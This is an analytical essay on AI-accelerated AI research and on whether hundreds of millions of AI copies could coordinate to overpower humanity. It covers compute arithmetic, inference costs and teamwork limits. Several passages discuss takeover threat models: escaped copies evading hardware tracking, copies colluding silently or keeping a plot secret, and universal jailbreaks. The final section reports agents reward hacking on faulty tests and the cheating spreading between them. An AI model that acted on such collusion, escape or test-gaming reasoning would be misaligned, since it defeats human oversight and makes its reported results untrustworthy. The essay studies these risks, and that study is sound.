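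In the closest outside look at a company's research, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and says the estimate falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

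Outsiders cannot fully check this result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Still, the result surprised people who follow the field closely. Researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

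An intelligence explosion requires each improvement in AI to bring the next one sooner, so research that ran steadily at twice its previous speed would not be one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The record is still too short to tell whether the acceleration will compound.

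Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, asked two forecasters how likely it was that an intelligence explosion before 2029 would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil put the chance at about 20% and Daniel Kokotajlo at over 50%. Erdil's low figure does not imply that AI would stay at human level for long. His median date for full automation is 2040, so he may expect human-level AI to arrive later.

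### More copies instead of better ones

The feedback loop in Karnofsky's argument adds copies without making any of them more capable. Eth and Davidson similarly distinguish improvements in efficiency, which let AI do the same things with less computation, from improvements in capability, which let it do new things or do the same things better. As an example of efficiency, they cite image recognition, where researchers cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017. With a similar gain for human-level AI, the chips that had run one million copies could run 18 million.

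In practice, a population of AIs that grew through efficiency research would usually become more capable too, unless a plateau or a ban on training prevented it. If training takes less compute, developers can use the compute they save to train a larger and more capable model. The feedback loop in which AIs do research that lets developers run even more of them depends on the same r as the software explosion. If r is below 1, the population still grows, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

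A weaker form of Karnofsky's argument still works without this loop. The first several hundred million copies in his Cold Takes essay run on the hardware that trained the model, so they don't require research on efficiency. Further growth would depend on the supply of chips, and a dangerous number of copies would be much less likely to appear before anyone had prepared.

The loop would be most valuable to escaped copies, which would have few chips and could not easily buy more without attracting attention. More efficient software would let them run more copies on the same chips. It would also make them harder to police, since, as Eth and Davidson point out, most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking hardware. But a small group of escaped copies would have little computing power for experiments, and would probably gain more by copying what the large AI companies had already discovered.

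## How many copies could run at once

The number of human-equivalent workers that a stock of chips can support comes from a single division:

population = available compute ÷ compute needed per worker

Available compute and compute per worker are both uncertain. Available compute depends on whose chips are counted, since even the largest AI company has only a fraction of the world's. Compute per worker depends on how much calculation a model needs to do a person's day of work, which nobody can yet measure for human-level AI. Forecasters have to use figures from current models or the human brain, and their estimates range from a few thousand workers to several billion.

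### Karnofsky's 300 million

Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million copies comes from a footnote in his Cold Takes essay. He supposed that training the first human-level AI would take 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy would take 10^14 FLOP/s. If the developer then spent the same amount of computation on running copies, it would get

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

of work, or about 300 million years. That is enough for 300 million copies to run for a year, which is about 6% of the world's working-age population of 5 billion.

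This percentage understates the amount of work, because copies can run around the clock. If a copy gets as much done in an hour as a person does, it works the equivalent of three eight-hour shifts a day, and 300 million copies do the daily work of more than 900 million people. The number of copies that can run at once also depends on how long training took. A developer that trained its model over a year would have enough chips to run about 300 million copies. One that did the same training in 100 days would need over three times as many chips, and could run nearly 1.2 billion copies.

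Karnofsky took his inputs from a report by Cotra, which used "biological anchors", such as the computing power of the brain, to estimate how much compute powerful AI would need. He chose values that fit human-level AI arriving around 2036. He assumed ten times as much training compute as her central estimate of what would be available that year, and a tenth of her central estimate of the compute needed to run each copy. With her central estimates of 10^29 FLOP for training and 10^15 FLOP/s for running, the answer would be about 3 million copies for a year, a hundred times fewer than his figure. Karnofsky points out that her central assumptions as a whole would give an even larger population than his, because human-level AI would take more compute to train and so arrive later, when developers have more chips.

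By this method, the more computation it takes to train human-level AI, the more copies could run at once. The largest publicly known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Using Karnofsky's figure for the computation needed to run one copy, that would be enough to run about 160,000 copies for a year. The computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. At that pace, developers would reach 10^30 FLOP around 2030, though shortages of electric power could delay them until the mid-2030s.

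### What OpenAI could run in 2025

In October 2025 Epoch AI started from real chips instead, and asked how many human-equivalent workers OpenAI could deploy on tasks its models could already do, using GPT-5 as the example. Epoch estimated from press reports that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models. Chips running a language model reach only a fraction of their rated speed, which Epoch put at 5 to 30%, so OpenAI's could perform about 10^25 FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP for each token, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

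Epoch checked this estimate against usage. ChatGPT was sending around 4 billion messages a day. If each averaged 4,000 tokens, and other companies' software added another 25%, GPT-5 was producing about 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion.

Estimating how many workers those tokens equal is harder. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers, assuming a GPT-5 token is as useful as a token of human thought. Epoch's other estimate is based on finished work. On the software tasks that METR uses to test models, GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do what takes a programmer an hour. At that rate, eight hours of work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of only 2.4 to 24 million workers.

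Epoch's combined median estimate is 7 million, more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer. Its 90% interval runs from 400,000 to about 300 million. But METR's tasks are more clearly defined than most jobs, and a model that needs a million tokens to fix a well-described bug may need far more to run a project.

Karnofsky's figure is much higher than Epoch's mostly because it assumes a larger stock of chips. The two roughly agree on how much computing power a worker needs. OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day is about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. At Karnofsky's 10^14 FLOP/s per copy, it would support about 1.2 million copies running continuously, or 3.5 million eight-hour workers. That is half of Epoch's median, a small difference given that Epoch's interval spans a factor of 750. But Karnofsky's training budget, spread over a year, is 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP a day, about 270 times what OpenAI had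 for running models.

Other forecasters assume that running one worker takes as much computing power as the brain, often put at 10^15 FLOP/s. OpenAI's chips would then have run about 116,000 copies continuously, around a sixtieth of Epoch's median. This number is hard to interpret because it describes how much computation might be enough with the right software, which nobody has written. Current models need much less computation than the brain for some tasks, such as translation, and cannot do others however much computation they use.

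### From one company to the whole world

OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year. If that continued, the company would reach Karnofsky's 270-fold increase by late 2029. It could get there sooner by renting other people's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. Much of the rest went to tasks such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see on social media.

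Epoch's October estimate is equivalent to about 15 workers per H100-equivalent. The world had roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, which could have supported more than 230 million workers if all of them had run models as efficiently as OpenAI's did. Karnofsky's running cost gives about 115 million. Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and another year of growth at that rate would bring these totals to roughly 600 million and 300 million by the end of 2026. "Several hundred million" is thus a reasonable estimate of how many workers at GPT-5's level of ability all the world's AI chips could support now, but it is far too high for any one company.

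A company with the first human-level AI might soon run it on rented chips as well as its own. If each copy could do a skilled person's remote work, the company could afford to outbid almost any other customer for computing power, and cloud providers would have a strong incentive to rent to it. A government might prevent this on national security grounds. The supply of chips and data centres also sets a limit. Epoch calculates that if two leading developers began with a fifth of the world's AI compute and grew a third faster than everyone else, they would hold about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry could build. Spending on chips and data centres is already close to $1 trillion a year, and Epoch thinks it would have to more than double annually to keep the leaders' compute growing fourfold.

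Chips can also run fewer copies at once when each copy has more text to keep track of. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models this for Kimi K2.6, an openly available Chinese model about as capable as GPT-5. The calculation uses a rack of 72 Nvidia chips, which can hold one set of weights and run hundreds of copies from it at once. To write each token, the chips have to fetch the weights from memory, and the copies can share that work. But the chips also have to fetch a stored record of everything each copy has read so far, and copies working on different things cannot share those records. In Epoch's idealised calculation, a rack reaches its maximum output at about 870 simultaneous users when each request contains 8,000 tokens of text, and at about 130 when each contains 25,000.

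Epoch applied a more realistic version of the model to the 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips that existed at the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of global AI compute. The table shows the results and how many eight-hour workers the chips would support if each worker needed 0.8 to 8 million tokens a day, as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks.

| Text read per request | Tokens written per second | Eight-hour workers |
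|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 220 million to 2.2 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 65 to 650 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 5 to 54 million |

Ordinary coding agents read about 25,000 tokens per request, but long sessions reach several hundred thousand. An AI worker that kept months of a project in context would belong at the bottom of the table or below it, unless developers found a more efficient form of memory. Human-level AI would have to do long, messy work, so the larger totals probably overstate how many copies could run at once.

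Those chips are also already in use. Epoch found that the world's capacity to produce tokens from a model of fixed size was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while demand seemed to be growing about tenfold. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, which could exceed what the Blackwell chips can produce at the longest lengths. A new population of human-level workers would have to take chips away from people already paying for them. A company could do that by paying more, but escaped copies would first have to get the money.

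### How running costs grow with training

Forecasts for later years diverge even more, because forecasters have to guess how much more compute a model will need to run when its developer uses more compute to train it. Suppose a developer completes a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days, which is close to the most that electricity supplies may permit by 2030. Its machines must perform about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Suppose also that one worker needs ten words (13.3 tokens) a second, a generous allowance for everything a person reads, writes and thinks. The number of workers those machines could run would still vary enormously, depending on how much compute the model needs per token.

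| Assumed cost of running the model | Workers at one time |
|---|---|
| Grows in proportion to training compute, at GPT-3's ratio | 7,800 |
| Grows in proportion to training compute, at GPT-4's ratio | 520,000 |
| Equals the brain's 10^15 FLOP/s | 23 million |
| Grows with the square root of training compute, starting from GPT-4 | 50 million |
| Stays at GPT-4's level | 5 billion |

The choice of human speed matters much less than this. If we set human speed at typing speed, about 52 words a minute, instead of ten words a second, the figure in every row except the brain's would rise about elevenfold.

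The lowest figure rests on an assumption that no longer describes how developers work. Training takes roughly six operations for each weight in the model on each token of training text, and running the model takes roughly two for each token it writes. A model trained on D tokens therefore costs 3D times as much to train as it costs to write a single token. If training lasts T seconds and a worker needs s tokens a second, then

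population = 3D ÷ (T × s)

The size of the model cancels out, leaving only the amount of training text. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, so D is 3 × 10^11, T is 8.64 million and the population is 7,800. The population would be the same in 2030 only if a developer built a far larger model and trained it on no more text than GPT-3. Models of GPT-4's generation were already trained on about 10 trillion tokens.

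The square-root row follows the standard recipe, which Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains in an appendix. To make the best use of ten times more training compute, a developer makes the model about three times larger and trains it on about three times more text. Each copy takes about three times as much computing power to run, but the developer has ten times as much, so it can run about three times as many copies. Karnofsky's premise is that training a model takes far more computing power than running it, and this gap widens as models grow.

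Prices have often been at least as favorable as the last row assumes, even though that row looks extravagant. Epoch notes that GPT-4o cost customers a quarter to a sixth as much as GPT-4 did at launch, despite being a better model. More efficient designs and chips more than offset the expense of the added ability. It is much less certain that they will keep doing so all the way to human level, because developers have also found a way to improve models that makes them more expensive to run.

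### Ord's objection

Since late 2024, much of developers' progress has come from reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. A model can do better on a hard problem if it uses more inference compute. Toby Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that this could weaken the argument from numbers, because if developers use 100 times more inference to reach a given level of ability, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once.

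Applying the full 100-fold increase in reasoning would cut Karnofsky's 300 million copies to 3 million and Epoch's 7 million workers at OpenAI to 70,000. Ord adds that one could equally think of the same number of copies working 100 times more slowly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects millions of copies that each work 10 to 100 times faster than a person. With 100 times more reasoning, those copies would work at human speed or slower.

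At first, the price of a copy might matter even more than the number of copies. Karnofsky describes a loop in which AIs earn the money for more chips, which works only if a copy earns more than it costs. Ord thinks the first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace, in which case the loop would not start immediately. Researchers could then study the systems, and governments could see them demonstrated, before there were enough of them to transform anything.

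The number of copies that could run at once depends heavily on how AI reaches human level. Forethought's rule of thumb is that 100 times more inference improves a model about as much as 25 times more training. Under the standard recipe, if a developer built 25 times more computing power for training, each copy would need five times as much computing power to run, so the developer could run five times as many copies as before. If the developer instead kept its old chips and used 100 times more inference, it could run a hundredth as many copies as before.

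However, one good reason not to apply the full hundredfold cut is that Epoch's lower conversion already includes some of it. The 0.8 to 8 million tokens that GPT-5 needs for a day's programming include its reasoning, and they are 3 to 33 times the number a person uses in thinking. The cut applies more fully to the 80 million figure, which treats machine and human tokens as equal.

Ord also notes that users can adjust inference to the task, spending 1,000 times as much on a deep mathematical problem as on something a model can answer by intuition. Suppose one task in ten needs 100 times as much computation as before and the rest need the same amount. The average task then needs about 11 times as much, and the number of copies that can run at once falls to about 9% of what it was. Most of a skilled person's work is fairly routine, so an uneven increase like this seems more likely than a uniform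 one. But a plan to overpower humanity may depend most on the difficult tasks.

Extra inference sometimes means running many copies on the same problem and keeping the best answer. The chips still run as many copies, but a hundred of them might together do one person's work. The number of agents would stay the same even though they did less work in total, which is another reason to count human-equivalent workers.

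Developers can also use compute-heavy reasoning to train a model that needs less reasoning. Forethought describes how DeepMind did this in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go. Its neural network guided a search through thousands of possible moves, and DeepMind then trained the network to predict the results of the search. After many repetitions, the network could play without search at about the level of a human professional, with a rating of 3,055. With search, it reached 5,185, far above any person, so the strongest play still needed search. Go has clear rules and an undisputed winner, and it is uncertain how well the method would work for jobs whose results are hard to score.

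### Costs and capacity in 2026

Even a real hundredfold handicap might not last long. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a cost 100 times too high would fall to an ordinary level in about 22 months. But estimates of the rate vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one analysis with falls of between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, and another with a 24.5-fold fall on one mathematics test and only a 3.2-fold fall on a harder one. At 3.2-fold a year, the handicap would take almost four years to disappear.

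All these figures measure how quickly it becomes cheaper to match something an AI has already done. We can't infer much from them about what the first human-level model will cost at release. Developers tend to spend efficiency gains on improving their best model, so it stays expensive. Ord could therefore be right that the first population will be small, but the population could still be very large two years later. Benchmarks may also exaggerate the fall in cost, because developers can train a small, cheap model to do well on the kinds of questions in a test without making it equally good at a job.

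Epoch's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power rose 2.6-fold. Epoch reached the higher figure by counting memory and the connections between chips as well as arithmetic, which makes sense because chips spend so much time fetching records for long tasks. If OpenAI's capacity grew at the world's rate, the 7 million workers Epoch estimated for October 2025 would have become about 32 million a year later, with no change in the model. The capacity that the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023 during the first rush to buy chips, according to Epoch AI.

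The best current evidence for Ord's side is what AI companies spend on AI for their own researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. In mid-August the figure was a little over $600. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds the same rapid growth, and Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the heaviest users were using $23,000 a day.

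For comparison, Epoch calculated in 2025 that GPT-5 could do an hour of a programmer's work on METR's tasks for $1 to $10, or $8 to $80 for an eight-hour day. OpenAI's median researcher now uses 30 to 300 times that much. If all this AI did only as much as one additional researcher, Ord's factor of 100 would be about right for research work. The resulting population would be small. OpenAI's Greg Brockman testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about $137 million a day. Epoch guesses that OpenAI's models cost about half their list price to run, so each worker would cost $1,200 a day. OpenAI's entire compute budget would support about 114,000 workers, leaving nothing for training or customers.

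Nobody knows how much work the $2,400 buys, though. Some of it is spent on failed attempts, since agents finish only 46% of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, according to Udinmwen. On the other hand, a researcher can run several agents at once, and may use them for experiments that would not have been worth a person's time. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. This measures the agents' effort, and an agent's day may achieve much more or much less than a person's. If the median researcher's AI did the work of ten people, the budget would support over a million workers.

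At list prices, $2,400 a day comes to about $600,000 over a working year, which is more than most skilled people earn. At that price, human-level AI would be worth buying for AI research and a few other very well-paid jobs, but too expensive for most of the economy. If its cost fell 13-fold a year, the same work would cost about $185 a day after one year and $14 after two.

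## Whether many copies would work as one force

Several hundred million copies would threaten people only if they could get far more done together than a few of them could, and if they used that ability against people. They could be very productive together without sharing a goal, or share a goal but be too disorganised to achieve it. Researchers tested the first condition many times in 2025 and 2026, though mostly with small teams, and have hardly tested the second.

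### What copying adds

A company that needs a thousand more engineers has to find them, pay them while they learn its software, and wait months before they are much use. It avoids all this if it can copy an AI agent instead, even in the middle of a job. Suppose one agent has spent three weeks learning how a bank's payment system works. The bank can save the record of everything the agent has read and written, then start a hundred agents from that record, each with the same three weeks of experience. The copies also work around the clock, and if one goes wrong, the bank can restart it from an earlier point.

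What copies learn after they separate is harder to share. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it runs, so a discovery by one copy reaches the others only if they read its notes or if the developer trains a new version on its work. People have the same difficulty sharing what they learn through notes. But a developer can give every copy a new skill on the same day by replacing the weights, whereas a human profession may need a generation to retrain.

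### Jobs that have to be done in order

Engineers use Amdahl's law to predict how much faster a computer will finish a job if they add processors. The law also applies to teams of agents. If s workers can divide a share p of a job among themselves, they finish it faster than one worker by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If 95% of a task can be split among copies working in parallel, Amdahl's law implies that a hundred copies would finish about 17 times as fast as one, and no number of copies could finish more than 20 times as fast. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) timed teams of different sizes on the same work and found that the law set an upper limit on their gains. Teams gained most on work that split into independent parts and almost nothing on work where each step depended on the one before.

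This limit applies to a single job, and a large population of AIs can do many jobs at once. AIs trying to break into ten thousand companies could assign a team to each one, but AIs building a chip factory would have to wait for the foundations before installing the machines. Extra copies would therefore help much more with some parts of a takeover than with others.

Dividing a job badly can also make the results worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. On financial analysis, teams with a managing agent scored 63.1% on average, against 34.9% for single agents. On planning tasks in the computer game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and teams whose members worked separately scored 17.0%, against 56.8%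 for single agents.

The researchers looked at the agents' logs to find out why. To make a wall out of diorite, a kind of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A managed team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to make the wall, although the first two jobs were redundant. In the financial tasks, by contrast, several agents could read different kinds of documents at the same time, while a single agent had to read them one after another.

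Kim and colleagues gave each team about the same total computing power as the single agent, so each team member had less. That comparison suits a company deciding how to use the chips it has, but it underestimates Karnofsky's population, which grows by adding chips along with copies. They also found that adding agents tended to make the results worse once a single agent could do more than about 45% of a set of tasks. This result may matter more for human-level AI, because copies that are individually very capable may have less to gain from teamwork on the tasks they can already do.

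### The cost of working together

A group of n workers contains n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs who might need to talk. Ten workers make 45 pairs, and a million make about 500 billion. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that even in small teams, adding copies of one model first raised the team's performance and then lowered it, while the number of tokens used grew with the square of the number of copies. On logical reasoning, the accuracy of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B fell by 27% between one copy and eight.

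Agents do especially badly when each has only part of the information. *Silo-Bench* (2026) compared such teams with a single agent that had all of it. Teams of two performed 15 to 49% worse than the single agent. Teams of 50 performed 80 to 100% worse on the harder tasks, although success on the easiest ones stayed above 40% even with 100 agents. Larger teams also communicated more sparsely, even though they needed to communicate more. In practice, a single agent often could not work with all the information, because a very large project would have more than fits in its memory.

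More agents can produce more while wasting a larger share of their effort. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), researchers doubled a group from 10 agents to 20, and with most models the larger group completed more tasks. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 99.8% to 73.2% on a measure of how efficiently the agents handled requests and turned in finished work, and OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 95.4% to 46.8%.

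Human organisations avoid most of those 500 billion conversations by having managers. If each manager can supervise ten others, a million workers need about 111,000 managers in six layers. A message between workers in distant departments might then pass through 11 managers. If each manager lost 5% of the message, a little over half would arrive. Copies could probably do better, since they can forward a document in full, but somebody still has to decide which of a million documents each copy should read.

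Better organisation seems to help agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that adding agents did not bring proportional gains, but that planning which agents communicate with each other reduced the overhead. In *Waggle* (2026), researchers trained a rule that each agent follows using only what it can see nearby. With 64 agents, the rule solved 58.2% of Silo-Bench's tasks. When the researchers doubled the group to 128 without retraining, it kept 82.9% of that success rate, and no agent had to handle an ever-growing number of messages.

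Coordination therefore looks like a skill that developers can train, and they have strong commercial reasons to do so. The early failures are poor evidence of a permanent limit. But a rule that works for 128 agents may not work for a hundred million, and success still fell by a sixth when the number of agents doubled from 64 to 128. If it fell by that much with every doubling, a million agents would succeed only about 7% as often as 64 did.

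Returns may also diminish in AI research, where extra copies would matter most to the speed of progress. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes the performance of a group of research agents with a formula in which the number of agents, N, enters only through its logarithm:

score = 100 × g ÷ (g + 1), where g = α × log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1)

Here t is the time the agents have, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the results. Once N is large, going from 1,000 agents to 10,000 adds about as much to g as going from 10,000 to 100,000. The researchers chose a formula with diminishing returns in advance, so a good fit is only moderate evidence that returns diminish. The score also cannot exceed 100, whereas open-ended research has no maximum.

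### Mistakes that every copy shares

If a hundred people check a plan, each may notice something the others missed. A hundred copies of one model will tend to miss the same things. Statisticians measure this loss with the effective size of a group:

effective size = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

N is the number of members and ρ is the correlation between their answers. If ρ is 0, a group of 100 counts as 100 independent opinions. If ρ is 0.5, it counts as about two, and a million members would count as no more than two.

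*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) applied this measure to teams of up to 30 agents. In a debate, each agent answered a question alone, then revised its answer twice after seeing the others'. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, 30 debating copies gave no more variety of answers than one. On difficult arithmetic problems, the effective size of a debating team levelled off at about 1.8, while copies that reread only their own earlier answers reached about 6. Debate improved many individual answers, but it also made the copies agree with each other. Mixing models from different families was the only remedy tested that raised the limit on effective team size. Most of the models were small and much weaker than today's best.

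Even models from different developers make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula above, any number of models with errors this correlated would be worth at most 1.3 independent forecasters, while a large crowd of people would be worth between 3 and 10.

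*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Better models may not make these shared errors less common, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

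These results are about judgement rather than labour. A thousand copies writing different parts of a program do a thousand copies' work even if they think alike. Shared errors matter when copies check each other or need a variety of ideas. A secret plan to overpower people would need a lot of checking because the copies could not rehearse it, and a flaw that one copy could not see might escape all of them. People who found a way to trick one copy could also use it on the rest. *The IABIED statement is not literally true* describes this weakness when discussing how to keep a huge population of AIs safe. Its example is a universal jailbreak, an input that makes every copy abandon its rules, and it suggests giving each copy slightly different filters so that no single input works on all of them.

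### The 950-agent search for a new enzyme system

Searching a large database is close to the ideal task for many copies of an AI, because each copy can search a different part. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (September 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude agents had searched DNA databases and found a system with features reminiscent of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic said its scientists had given only high-level direction.

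About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, or roughly 20,000 agent-hours. If an agent did as much in an hour as a person, that would be about ten years of one person's work. Nobody has measured how much of the agents' work a person would have needed to do.

Biologists disputed how much the agents had discovered. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the agents flagged a repeating pattern around an enzyme that scientists already knew. One biologist wrote in a post that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The head of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed the post. Bassi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that Anthropic's experts did not know what the system does.

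The pattern may not have been new either. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist associated with the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already found it and had been sharing its research with Claude. He wondered whether Anthropic had learned from those conversations, but the company denied that it had. In Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

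Even if a small human team reached the result first, the agents' speed is impressive. Mestre's suggestion that people guided the agents matters more here. If people chose where to look and what to look for, the search shows that copies can carry out a well-designed job in parallel, but it provides little evidence about whether they could design one. The biologists' complaint also fits Amdahl's law. The agents finished the divisible part in a day, but each of the remaining laboratory experiments depends on the one before it and takes as long as the cells take to grow.

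### Finding work for several hundred million copies

Karnofsky's scenario also requires someone to put hundreds of millions of new workers to use within about a year. A trading firm that suddenly gained a million staff would need to write job descriptions, create departments and decide who reports to whom, and its managers could not supervise so many people. Running a million drones over a city might be easier because each would do much the same thing, whereas even a thousand knowledge workers have to do tasks in the right order, avoid duplicating each other's work and give customers consistent information.

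Useful ideas also take time to become products. A company has to build prototypes, find suppliers, run trials, satisfy regulators and persuade people to buy, while its competitors lobby against it. If the first developer of human-level AI had a lead of only six months to two years, much of the return might come after rivals had caught up. The developer might therefore run many fewer copies than it could, because the extra copies would earn less than their electricity cost.

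But companies have been reorganising around weaker agents for years, so human-level AI will not arrive suddenly at firms that have never used AI. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 such agents doing research and engineering at once. Copies could also manage other copies, and research may divide into separate projects more easily than most office work. A government might put copies to work faster than a company could by giving them military tasks, which would be more dangerous.

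With slow absorption, people would choose to run fewer copies, so fewer could later turn against them. It would do less to limit copies that had already escaped. Hostile copies would need some organisation, but they would not need to win over customers or wait for a regulator's approval, and they might not need hundreds of millions of members.

### Whether copies would take the same side

Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay assumes that AIs would coordinate against people. The best argument for this is that copies of a model start with the same weights, so they would all share any hostile aim that training had produced. Revolutionaries have to find others who share their cause and work out whom to trust. A copy would already know a great deal about the others, because it could ask itself what it would do in their position. Copies might even coordinate without sending messages, if each concluded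 that a certain event was the best moment to act. Developers also train agents to work in teams, which gives them practice at predicting one another.

Copies with the same aim can still be rivals if each wants its own work to score highest, whereas copies that all want humanity to lose power have a common cause. Instructions and surroundings can also set copies against each other, as when one guards a bank's network and another with the same weights tests its defences. Models from different developers do not even share weights.

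A conspiracy would also have to stay secret. Suppose each copy had a one-in-a-million chance of reporting the plot, independently of the others. A plot with a million members would have a 37% chance of staying secret, and one with ten million would have about one chance in 22,000. Identical copies would not decide independently, however. If one would stay silent, most of the others probably would too, which helps the plotters, but if one would report the plot, so would nearly all the others.

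An AI might also have good reasons to side with people. Developers stage opportunities for AIs to misbehave, so a copy invited to join a revolt could not easily tell whether the invitation was genuine or a test. By reporting it, the copy might earn trust and avoid retraining. If it joined, it would have to rely on promises that no court would enforce. Karnofsky imagines AIs telling potential human allies that AIs will probably end up in charge and will treat their helpers well. People could make offers to AIs too, and might find it easier to make them credible because they already control the chips and electricity. How much these reasons would matter depends on what the AIs wanted. An AI whose aims people would never tolerate would have little to gain from their trust.

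Copies of an AI would need to communicate to carry out a complicated plot together. Current models can use a communication channel when they have one, and OpenAI's models have left messages for one another. But developers decide which copies can exchange messages, and they can read those messages. A company could run a million copies that never interact and still get useful work from them, although it would lose the benefits of teamwork.

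### How cheating spread among agents

The closest large test of group misconduct is *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid registered each experiment's design before running it and counted 20,111 agents, about 16,000 of which ran on a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

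Each agent had to solve a programming problem and could run a set of tests on its code. One test had the wrong answer marked as correct, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write special cases for their inputs. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or stop and report the fault. To pass, an agent had to cheat, for example by writing a special case that returned the faulty test's wrong answer.

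Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record, which showed each member's code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no example to follow, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

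Rejecting a cheat gave only partial protection. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the record still showed later agents a method that passed the test, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat there cheated anyway.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network, and none of the code was marked as accepted. Over four rounds, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30%. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the final share was 12%.

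Warnings worked well if they came early. In a smaller experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning cut that number to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But once the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

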